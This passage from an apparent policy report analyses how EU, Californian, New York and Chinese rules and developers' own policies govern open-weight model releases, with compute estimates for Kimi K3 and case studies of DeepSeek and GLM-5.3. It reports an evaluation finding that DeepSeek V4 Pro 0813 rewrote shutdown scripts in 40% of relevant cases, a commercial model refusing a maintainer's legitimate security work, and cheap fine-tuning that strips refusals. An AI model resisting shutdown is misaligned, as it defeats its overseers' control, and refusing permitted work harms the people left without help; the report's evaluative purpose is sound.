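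- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Only the last of these requires a public document, and that document is about data. The Act requires developers to record tests in the technical documentation, but it does not list tests they must run.

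Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and their foreign developers are also exempt from appointing a representative in the EU. A company that publishes an ordinary model under the MIT licence must therefore publish a description of its training data, but it need not prepare any record of safety tests for anyone. The Act justifies this by treating published weights, architecture and usage information as a high level of transparency. That is fair as a description of the model's design, but the weights don't show what the developer tested or found.

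The European Commission allows the exemption only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use, sets extra conditions for companies with many users, or requires a separate commercial licence for some uses. It may still restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, such as making weapons, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

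DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence on Inkling easily meet these conditions. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because it requires any company that sells access to language models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K2 licence only required very large businesses to display the model's name, and the Commission allows attribution conditions. Moonshot may therefore have lost an exemption from safety paperwork by trying to earn money from cloud companies, regardless of K3's capabilities.

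### When the EU requires testing

The exemption also does not apply to models with "systemic risk". This is the Act's term for risks, specific to the most capable models, that could spread widely and seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

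A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the computing threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. The Commission could therefore learn about an open-weight model months before anyone can download it. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite the computing it used, but must supply the evidence.

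The developer of a model in this class has four more duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), and protect the model against theft.

Article 55 does not mention fine-tuning attacks or any other test of a modified model. A regulator could reasonably argue that an evaluation of downloadable weights must include such a test to be state of the art, since OpenAI showed how to run one in August 2025. A developer could reply that the Act refers to standardised methods and that these tests have no standard form. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a company that tested only the released version would have a defence.

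A second gap concerns people who modify a model. They take on a developer's duties if the change significantly alters the model's capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission usually takes to be the case when the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Someone can remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, using far less compute than that. The Commission set the threshold high so that ordinary fine-tuning would not bring heavy obligations, which makes sense for a hospital or a small company. But it leaves the original developer as the only party likely to have a legal duty to consider what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

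### What the Code of Practice sends to the regulator

The Act leaves the details of testing to a voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote and the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to identify systemic risks, evaluate the model, set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed. Under the chapter's measure on safeguards, these should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This is the closest European guidance comes to requiring a tampering evaluation.

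The developer records its findings in a Model Report and gives the AI Office a copy by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, with a shorter one in the meantime. It does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. With open weights, the AI Office could therefore receive the full evidence up to three weeks after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled.

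The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A developer could therefore follow the Code fully and release weights with a model card that contains no safety results.

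Some of this secrecy is reasonable, and a company may be franker with a regulator if its competitors can't read the report. But a confidential report doesn't help the hosts and customers of an open-weight model, who have to choose their own safeguards.

The Code's incident-reporting rules also work less well for open weights. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten. If the model runs on someone else's computer, the signatory may never learn that it was involved, so the deadline may never start.

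### Which open-weight developers signed

In September 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included several companies that publish weights: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Cohere and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines Lab were not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had openly declined to sign.

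Most developers of the strongest open-weight models have therefore not signed the Code, but the Act still applies to them. The European Commission expects companies that have not signed to explain how they comply by other means, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories get a simpler route to compliance and possibly smaller fines. Whether that persuades a company to sign depends on how likely it thinks a fine is.

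### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, request changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, into compliance. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling came out later, so their developers had to comply from the day of release.

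The Commission also treats everything a developer builds on one main training run as a single model. If DeepSeek's April preview of V4 and the finished version from August share such a run, they are legally the same model at two stages. If V4 has systemic risk, DeepSeek's duty to assess it would have applied before the preview, and Concordia AI's assessment, published in November, could not make up for an earlier omission.

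### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, as a release of weights does.

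Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it deploys a new model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and must publish and follow a safety framework. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes, such as cyberattacks, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

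This is the closest any of the three jurisdictions comes to legally requiring companies to publish safety results by the day of release. It is weaker on testing because each company chooses its own methods and thresholds. A company can comply by meeting an undemanding framework, but if it publishes a strict one and ignores it, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies may also redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

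SB 53 applies a stricter test of marginal risk than most developers do. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it in a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but not information available only from other open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's main argument for releasing Inkling, that it added little to existing open models, would not by itself exempt a risk from the California law.

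But few open-weight models are likely to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses only about five billion of its parameters for each token (piece of text) it processes, so it would need to train on more than 3,000 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, about 200 times as many as Kimi K2 used. It is also far below the threshold for the EU's presumption. Neither law would have required OpenAI to run its worst-case study of the model.

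New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which emphasizes disclosure. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

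In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to follow SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The uncertainty may still discourage other states from passing stricter laws.

### The federal framework and open weights

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to The Next Web, the framework so far leaves out open-source models. Its exact scope is hard to confirm because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about it.

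The word "voluntary" may be misleading for American companies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Anthropic could comply because the weights were still on its own servers. The same order would have achieved very little against a developer that had already released its model's weights.

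A 30-day review that excludes open-weight models therefore misses the releases for which early findings matter most, since those releases cannot be undone. The exclusion makes more sense given the US government's limited power over the developers. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to show it unreleased models.

### China's tests and draft export controls

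China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, Moonshot needs approval to run the Kimi chatbot in China, but uploading weights to a foreign repository does not seem to require a separate filing.

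The required tests are more specific than anything in European or American law. A technical standard from 2024, since replaced by a national one, listed 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and privacy violations. A provider had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to 90% of them. It also had to show that the model refused at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

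These tests evaluate a service, and a filter around the model can help the service pass, so they show little about what someone could do with the weights on another computer. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. The results go to the regulator. The public can tell from a service's filing number that it passed, but not how well it did.

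Chinese authorities have generally encouraged open releases. When Moonshot launched K3, an announcement on the Beijing city government's website, Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, advertised that the full weights would follow soon. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models but is not guaranteed to continue.

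Draft export controls from October 2026 could change this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, a Chinese authority would for the first time formally decide whether some open-weight releases can go ahead. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. But licence applications are private, and officials could decide them for commercial or strategic reasons without requiring any safety tests.

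### Kimi K3 and the thresholds

Kimi K3 shows how much can depend on the way a developer counts its computing. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, a model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to adjust its weights. The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. K3 uses only a small part of its network at a time. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an analysis of Moonshot's own document, puts the active share at 104.2 billion of 2.78 trillion parameters. The active number is the right one to use here, because the other parameters do no work on that token. Using the total would make the estimate almost 27 times too high.

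Each training token therefore costs about 625 billion operations, and the total depends on how many tokens Moonshot used:

| Training tokens | Operations | EU presumption of systemic risk | California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Below |
| 16 trillion | 10²⁵ | At the threshold | Below |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 160 trillion | 10²⁶ | Above | At the threshold |

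The first row is the token count that *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported for K2, K3's predecessor. K2 had 32 billion active parameters, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU's threshold. If K3 used the same number of tokens, its training would be only 3% below the threshold.

But the formula covers only the main training, while the EU counts nearly everything that improves the model before release, including reinforcement learning and generating private training data. Generating a token without training on it takes about two operations per active parameter, so K3 would need to generate roughly 1.5 trillion tokens to make up the 3%. Moonshot created 51.2 million virtual machines in which K3 and related models could practise and be tested. If the models generated an average of about 29,000 tokens in each, that alone would be enough.

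But not all of that computing would count. The European Commission excludes computing used for evaluations and for training "parent" models whose abilities a developer passes on to another model. Moonshot trained nine such models and combined their skills in K3. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer with an honest estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ might have used as much as 1.26 × 10²⁵. K3 could therefore fall on either side of the threshold with the same capabilities.

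A fixed threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Moonshot reports that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much from its computing as K2 did, so 10²⁵ operations spent on K3 correspond to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ with K2's methods. This gives the Commission a strong reason to use its power to designate models below the threshold. But the Commission would need evidence of what those models can do, which ordinary open-source developers have no duty to prepare.

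If training K3 took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, Moonshot should have notified the Commission before or during training, tested for systemic risks and prepared documentation for the AI Office. If Europeans could use the hosted service, these duties would have applied from its opening on 16 July, eleven days before the weights were released. Moonshot could try to argue that K3 was not among the most advanced models. K3's modest hacking scores would support that argument, but within hours of its launch it also topped a blind comparison of coding models, ahead of every closed competitor.

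If K3 is below the threshold and has not been designated, Moonshot would have no duty to test for systemic risks. It would probably still have to give the AI Office technical documentation on request, because of K3's licence. The Act itself would not require Moonshot to publish a safety evaluation even if K3 were above the threshold or designated. California's law would apply only if Moonshot had trained K3 on about ten times as many tokens as K2, which is unlikely.

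### When the weights have already been copied

If Moonshot had broken these rules, the European Commission could ask it under *Article 93* to restrict, withdraw or recall K3. Moonshot could close its service to Europeans and delete its official copy of the weights, but it could not recall copies that others had downloaded. A fine could be hard to collect if the company had few assets in Europe. A foreign developer must appoint a representative whom the Commission can contact, but a company willing to ignore the Act might not appoint one.

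The best targets for enforcement may be the cloud companies that host Moonshot's K3. The model takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs expensive hardware, so most customers will rent it from one of these companies. Unlike DeepSeek's MIT licence, K3's licence requires nearly all of them to have an agreement with Moonshot. Those agreements would give regulators a list of firms to ask about, many with assets and customers in Europe.

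A foreign developer also can't keep a model outside the Act just by forbidding its use in Europe. If the developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would then have to meet the provider's duties, which include testing the model if it has systemic risk. This should make businesses cautious about adopting an untested model, though it will not deter a criminal who downloads one.

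Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. This broader objection to national rules is persuasive against a ban on releases in one country. It is weaker against a duty to test and publish, which leaves American companies free to release their models and mainly requires them to spend time and money.

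The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and it could get a copy of an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. European hosts could have learned from a test in August which filters K3 needed. To influence the release, the Commission would have had to start when Moonshot planned the training run. The two-week notification rule would give it that chance only if Moonshot expected to cross 10²⁵ operations and notified the Commission.

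## What can governance do when release outruns evaluation?

The law rarely requires developers to publish safety results before releasing weights, so developers usually set the first conditions on a release themselves. Governments and hosting companies could add a testing period before release, duties that increase with a model's capability, checks at hosting sites, and faster public testing. They can also prepare for models that no one will withhold.

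### DeepSeek's conditions for its own releases

DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. Liu reports that the company will run tests in all four areas on every model intended for open release, without using its servers' filters. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that the tests will cover a model's capabilities, its tendencies and how well DeepSeek's countermeasures work.

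DeepSeek uses the results to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk area, rather than basing the tier on an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This makes sense because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best available at persuasion. A "red line" in the policy is a level of risk the company will not accept.

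| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analyse the model against the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
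| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show and record a sufficient margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability. The committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It may invite outside experts when necessary. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release.

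A developer can make such a process work. OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, took the results to an internal safety group and then decided to publish. DeepSeek has not yet used its process for a real decision, and Liu doubts that companies will follow their own safety rules when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. Outsiders could therefore know that the committee had approved a release but be unable to judge whether it should have.

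The tests may also be too weak, because they leave the model's trained refusals in place. DeepSeek will underestimate what an attacker could get from its models unless it also retrains them to be harmful, as OpenAI did.

### How a rival's release can lower the tier

Because the tiers depend on comparisons, a model's tier can change while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 58 out of 100 on a hacking test, and the strongest open-weight model scores 50. A week before DeepSeek plans to release its model, a rival publishes the weights of one that appears to score 62, but no safety results.

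| Situation | DeepSeek's model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 58 | 50 | 80 | L2 |
| After the rival's release | 58 | 62 | 80 | L1 |
| After the release, if the rival's true score is 54 | 58 | 54 | 80 | L2 |

DeepSeek no longer needs its committee's approval because the rival, the least careful developer in the market, has already released its model.

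DeepSeek could argue that publishing a weaker model adds little marginal risk, because a hacker would download the rival's model instead. This is fair if the rival's score is accurate, but public benchmarks often overstate a model's ability, and the last row of the table shows the effect of a modest error. DeepSeek would have to test the rival's model with as much effort as its own. DeepSeek's model might also be cheaper to run or easier to strip of its safeguards, and either would attract users whom the rival's model would not.

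The problem is more serious if the rival's model is itself too dangerous. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for hacking is 70 and the rival's model scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 72 would be above the red line but below the rival, so it would be L1 and the policy would not require comparing it with the red line. The ordinary safety assessment might still stop the release, but it would be safer to apply the red lines in every tier and use the comparison with the rival only to decide how much more checking a model needs.

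V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's model from August, shows another weakness of ranking models by capability. Concordia AI found it less capable of harm than the best open-weight model in every area it tested. Under the new policy, those results would have made it L1 throughout, even though it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails. Concordia AI stresses that a less capable model is not necessarily less risky in use. Its comparison also included GLM-5.3, whose weights came out 15 days after V4 Pro 0813, so a comparison on the day of release might have put V4 Pro 0813 in a higher tier.

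### Z.AI's two-week hold on GLM-5.3

Z.AI had already tried something similar with one model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at hacking. Axios reported that the company said it would use the time to test and strengthen the safety controls, while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, reports that Z.AI describes the model's hacking abilities as "emergent" in its model card and says they developed faster than it had expected. Axios, however, reported that Z.AI had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. The company may have been surprised by how well the training worked, but it had good reason to plan the safety tests before the announcement.

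Z.AI said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), but it is less clear who did the testing. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six security companies that had worked with Z.AI before the announcement, and calls their work red-teaming. They were using the model to look for flaws in other people's software, however, and found 2,436 in 269 projects. This is strong evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, but it doesn't show how well the model resists misuse.

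Z.AI published its hacking scores in the model card. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above two leading closed models. This was franker than most release documents. But KIberblick concluded that nobody outside the company could judge what the two-week delay had achieved, and a comparison of the safeguards before and after it would have settled that.

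The weights came out on 28 August, a day after those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.AI may have strengthened the safeguards, but they could not withstand the simple attacks that Fasano and colleagues reported a month later.

The delay may have helped defenders more. Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). But the flaws found before the launch average about nine per project, and two weeks is a short time for maintainers to confirm and fix that many flaws and distribute the patches.

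KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a team with Z.AI's methods and budget could in principle have trained them towards the same hacking ability. A tampering evaluation of GLM-5.2 that included serious training in hacking could have revealed the danger two months before Z.AI announced it.

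### A fixed period between hosting and weights

Z.AI and Moonshot each chose their own interval between releasing a hosted model and publishing its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after eleven days. A government could instead set a minimum interval, or a group of developers could agree on one. The developer would give outside testers access on the day it opened its hosted service, and publish the weights only after the interval had ended and it had considered the test results.

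Some testers can already work fast enough. The British and American institutes published their hacking results for K3 seven days after its hosted launch. The next table shows which of the outside results from 2026 would have appeared within periods of different lengths, counted from the day each model first became available or, for GLM-5.3, from its announcement.

| Length of the period | Additional results published in time |
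|---|---|
| 14 days | British and American hacking tests of Kimi K3, security companies' tests of GLM-5.2 |
| 30 days | An independent audit of Kimi K3 |
| 60 days | CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 |
| 90 days | Japan's tests of GLM-5.3 |
| Over 90 days | Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 |

These figures probably overstate how much time testers need, because few of them had access to GLM-5.3 before its weights came out and none had a deadline. But some tests require more than hosted access. To find out what a model can do after retraining, a tester needs either the weights or a service that allows unrestricted fine-tuning. During a useful testing period, the developer would therefore give a few trusted testers a confidential copy of the weights.

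Waiting to release a model forfeits some of its benefit. We can estimate the loss roughly from the earlier example of a release with a benefit of 10 units and a 5% chance of being dangerous, where an imperfect test added 1.75 units of value. If the benefit arrives evenly over four months, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones, each week of delay loses nearly 0.6 units, so waiting for the test is worthwhile for up to three weeks. If the hosted service provides half the benefit in the meantime, the limit rises to six weeks. These numbers are invented, but they suggest waiting weeks rather than months for a typical model, and longer if early results are alarming.

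Developers will object that they will lose users to competitors who don't wait. This is a good reason to apply the same waiting period to everyone, and it means a voluntary one would be fragile. But the commercial loss may be smaller than it looks. Until the weights are public, only the developer can sell access to the model, so it doesn't compete with cheaper hosts.

Someone also needs the power to extend the period if testers find something alarming. DeepSeek's policy gives that power to its own committee. A public rule could give it to a regulator, at least for models that outperform every existing open model in a dangerous field.

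### Duties that grow with capability

Current laws impose the fullest duties on developers based mainly on how much computing they use in training. This approach can miss a dangerous model. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score, for example, more than doubled with no change to the base model. Lawmakers could instead use a cheap test to trigger these duties. A full run of ExploitBench cost $679 for GLM-5.3. At that price, testing the hacking ability of the dozen or so models that nine leading Chinese companies together release each month would cost about $8,000.

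A developer whose model scored well below the strongest open model would only have to publish that result. A developer whose model came close to the strongest open model, or beat it, would have to test modified versions of its model and publish the scores, the budget it assumed an attacker would have, a comparison with existing models, and the result that would have stopped the release. It could leave out dangerous details, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

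Scaling the duty matters because even a cheap test can do harm if a regulator blocks every model that fails it. In the same example, the test missed 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. A dangerous release caused 100 units of harm. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, testing every model and blocking those that fail adds

0.6 × p × (100 − 10) − 0.1 × (1 − p) × 10 = 55p − 1

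When a mandatory approval test catches a dangerous model, the gain is the harm avoided minus the benefit the model would have brought. When it blocks a safe model, that model's benefit is lost. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only when p, the probability that a model is dangerous, is above 1/55, or about 1.8%. Mandatory approval would do more harm than good for a small translation model, which is far less likely to be dangerous. A duty only to publish results avoids most of the loss from blocking safe models, because a false alarm leads to questions rather than a ban.

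Companies could still meet a vague duty with an easy test such as StrongREJECT, so the rule would have to name the tests or at least describe what they must measure. Poor settings could also produce a low screening score, as first happened by accident when the Japanese institute tested GLM-5.3, and a company that wanted a low score would have little reason to look for the mistake. Publishing the settings and the number of ungraded tasks would let others spot the mistake.

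Foreign developers may ignore the duty, leaving evaluation to their customers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* notes that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may need to test DeepSeek's weights themselves before using them in high-risk applications. That protects the people those organisations serve, but many companies might each pay to run the same test. A government could reduce this duplication by letting them rely on a published evaluation that meets its standard, which would also give foreign developers a commercial reason to produce one.

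### Checks at hosting sites and cloud companies

Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute a model's files, while cloud companies run the model for paying customers. Both could ask for safety evidence before offering a model, but they would need different checks.

A repository could require each uploader to state who tested the model, which version they tested and where the results are. If the uploader left this blank, the page would show that the model had no published evaluation. A modified version could list the original's results with a warning that they may no longer apply. This would take a small developer a few minutes and help honest users, who now have to search a technical report for a safety section that may not exist.

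Cloud companies that host a model could do more, because they can see who is using it and add filters. They could wait to offer a new model until someone has tested it, and check the identity of customers who want to use it for security work. They seem to do little of this now, since no host stopped the researchers who built attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3's licence shows that a developer can set conditions for hosts. According to KIberblick, companies that sell access to models must pass a security review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially if they and their affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. But the clause applies only to the largest cloud companies, which probably have the best security already. To prevent misuse, it would make more sense to review any host with weak controls,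 whatever its size.

Cloud companies that host models have influence because large models are hard to run. GLM-5.3 takes up about 1,500 gigabytes uncompressed. But KIberblick estimates that a version compressed to 467 gigabytes would just fit on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000, and GLM-5.3-Flash has fewer than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. Checks by cloud companies would therefore stop casual misuse and some organised crime, but not a group willing to buy its own machine.

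Developers and users could also move to another site. This is a strong objection to deleting models, since copies will reappear elsewhere, but developers would be unlikely to leave the most popular repository just to avoid filling in a form. Another worry is that a few private companies would end up deciding which models the public may use. A repository that only labels models leaves that choice with users, so repositories should try labeling models before banning them.

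Hosts could also tell governments which models people use. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to base their decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy open-weight models. Download counts are a poor guide to use, because someone can download a model and never run it. Cloud companies could publish monthly usage totals for each model without identifying customers, and public testers could use those totals to decide what to test next.

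### Faster public testing

Once a model's weights are out, public institutes can test it without anyone's permission, even if its developer is beyond the reach of domestic law. They struggle to do this quickly, and their speed depends more on staff than on computing time. A government could help by paying for a permanent team with its test software already built, and by keeping biologists and chemists on call to grade answers.

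Governments could also hire private organisations. In 2026 the European AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and Concordia AI was one of 20 organisations it selected to take part. Contracts for biology tests would be especially useful, since most outside results so far concern hacking.

Public testing lets developers pass the cost of testing to taxpayers, and some might do less of their own as a result. A government could recover the money by charging large developers a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings, as in DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI. It would struggle to collect the fee from a foreign company with no local business, but the public needs the results even if the developer doesn't pay.

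National institutes may also favour their own country's companies, or look as if they do. Public tests help, as the close agreement between testers on ExploitBench showed. Where the questions must stay private, institutes from different countries could run the tests jointly.

Outside researchers need legal protection as well as money. Someone who downloads a model under the MIT licence can test it without asking the developer, but a researcher who tests a hosted version may break its terms of service and lose the account. A researcher who removes a model's refusals or builds a working attack also creates something that a prosecutor could misread as criminal. In 2022 the US Justice Department set a precedent in computer security by telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal law against hacking.

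A similar legal protection for AI research could cover people who attack only systems they own or have permission to test, report serious findings before publishing them, and do not release any harmful version of the model. If a criminal claimed to be a researcher, a court could check the claim against these conditions. The protection would cost very little, and universities would benefit most because they have fewer lawyers than AI companies.

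### Defences that assume release

Some developers will publish dangerous models whatever anyone else does, so governments also need defences that do not depend on developers' cooperation. In computer security, this means finding and repairing flaws before attackers can use them. Models can already find thousands of flaws, but some of the repairs fall to volunteers who maintain free software. Paying those volunteers may do more good than another search for flaws.

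Defenders need models that will help them. KIberblick describes a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a vulnerability in the maintainer's own project. A downloaded model has no provider that can block such work. Developers of closed models could offer vetted defenders the same freedom, but a vetting programme is likely to reach well-known companies before lone volunteers.

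Releasing security fixes faster does little for a hospital that takes months to install them. It is more realistic to have suppliers install updates automatically, and to separate the hospital's systems so that one break-in does not stop all of them. Both measures would also help against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all, so the money is well spent even if open models turn out to add little risk.

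Defences are a poorer substitute for pre-release testing in biology than in any other field. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences, which makes it harder for someone who has already learned the theory from a model to act on it. Governments can also look for outbreaks earlier and prepare to make vaccines faster. But these defences take years to build and cannot reverse the first infections.

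### The case against restricting open release

If governments stop developers from releasing the weights of strong models, control of those models will stay with the few companies that can afford to train them and the governments that can give those companies orders. A US government order has already cut off Anthropic's customers from two models for almost three weeks. A model that nobody can switch off would protect a foreign hospital, or a newspaper that criticises a government, from losing access in this way.

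Restrictions also tend to favour large companies. A $500,000 evaluation is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $500 million a year, but half the budget of one that spends $1 million. Universities would lose research that requires access to the weights, including safety research. If America or Europe restricted its own developers, those developers' customers could still download Chinese models, which are already the strongest open ones.

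These arguments are convincing against a general ban, but they do not apply to publishing test results, which takes no model away from anyone and helps people outside the large companies know more about what they are using. A delay of a few weeks does hinder researchers, but much less than permanently losing access would.

The argument about power does apply to L3, the top tier of DeepSeek's policy. L3 begins where a model matches the leading closed models in a risk area, so DeepSeek faces the strictest condition just when its open model could end the closed developers' lead. DeepSeek might then keep some of its best models on its own servers, which would make it one of the companies that control who may use advanced AI. The policy offers a better option where possible, which is to remove the dangerous capability and publish the rest of the model. If that fails, withholding the weights is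 easiest to justify in biology, where other defences are weakest. For hacking, it may be enough to delay release and give defenders early access.

### Comparing the options

The options differ most in how quickly they could take effect and whether they need the developer's cooperation. The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Option | Time to take effect | Reach over foreign developers | Cost to small developers | Effect on open research |
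|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own conditions | Immediate | Only those that choose to adopt them | Whatever they can afford | Some strong models may stay closed |
| Fixed testing period | Months to agree, then weeks per model | Weak without control over hosts or sales | A short delay | A short delay |
| Duties scaled to capability | Probably years | Moderate, through customers and hosts | Low below the trigger, high above it | Better information about models |
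| Checks by hosts | Months | Strong for hosted use, weak for private copies | Low for labels | Small, unless hosts start to ban models |
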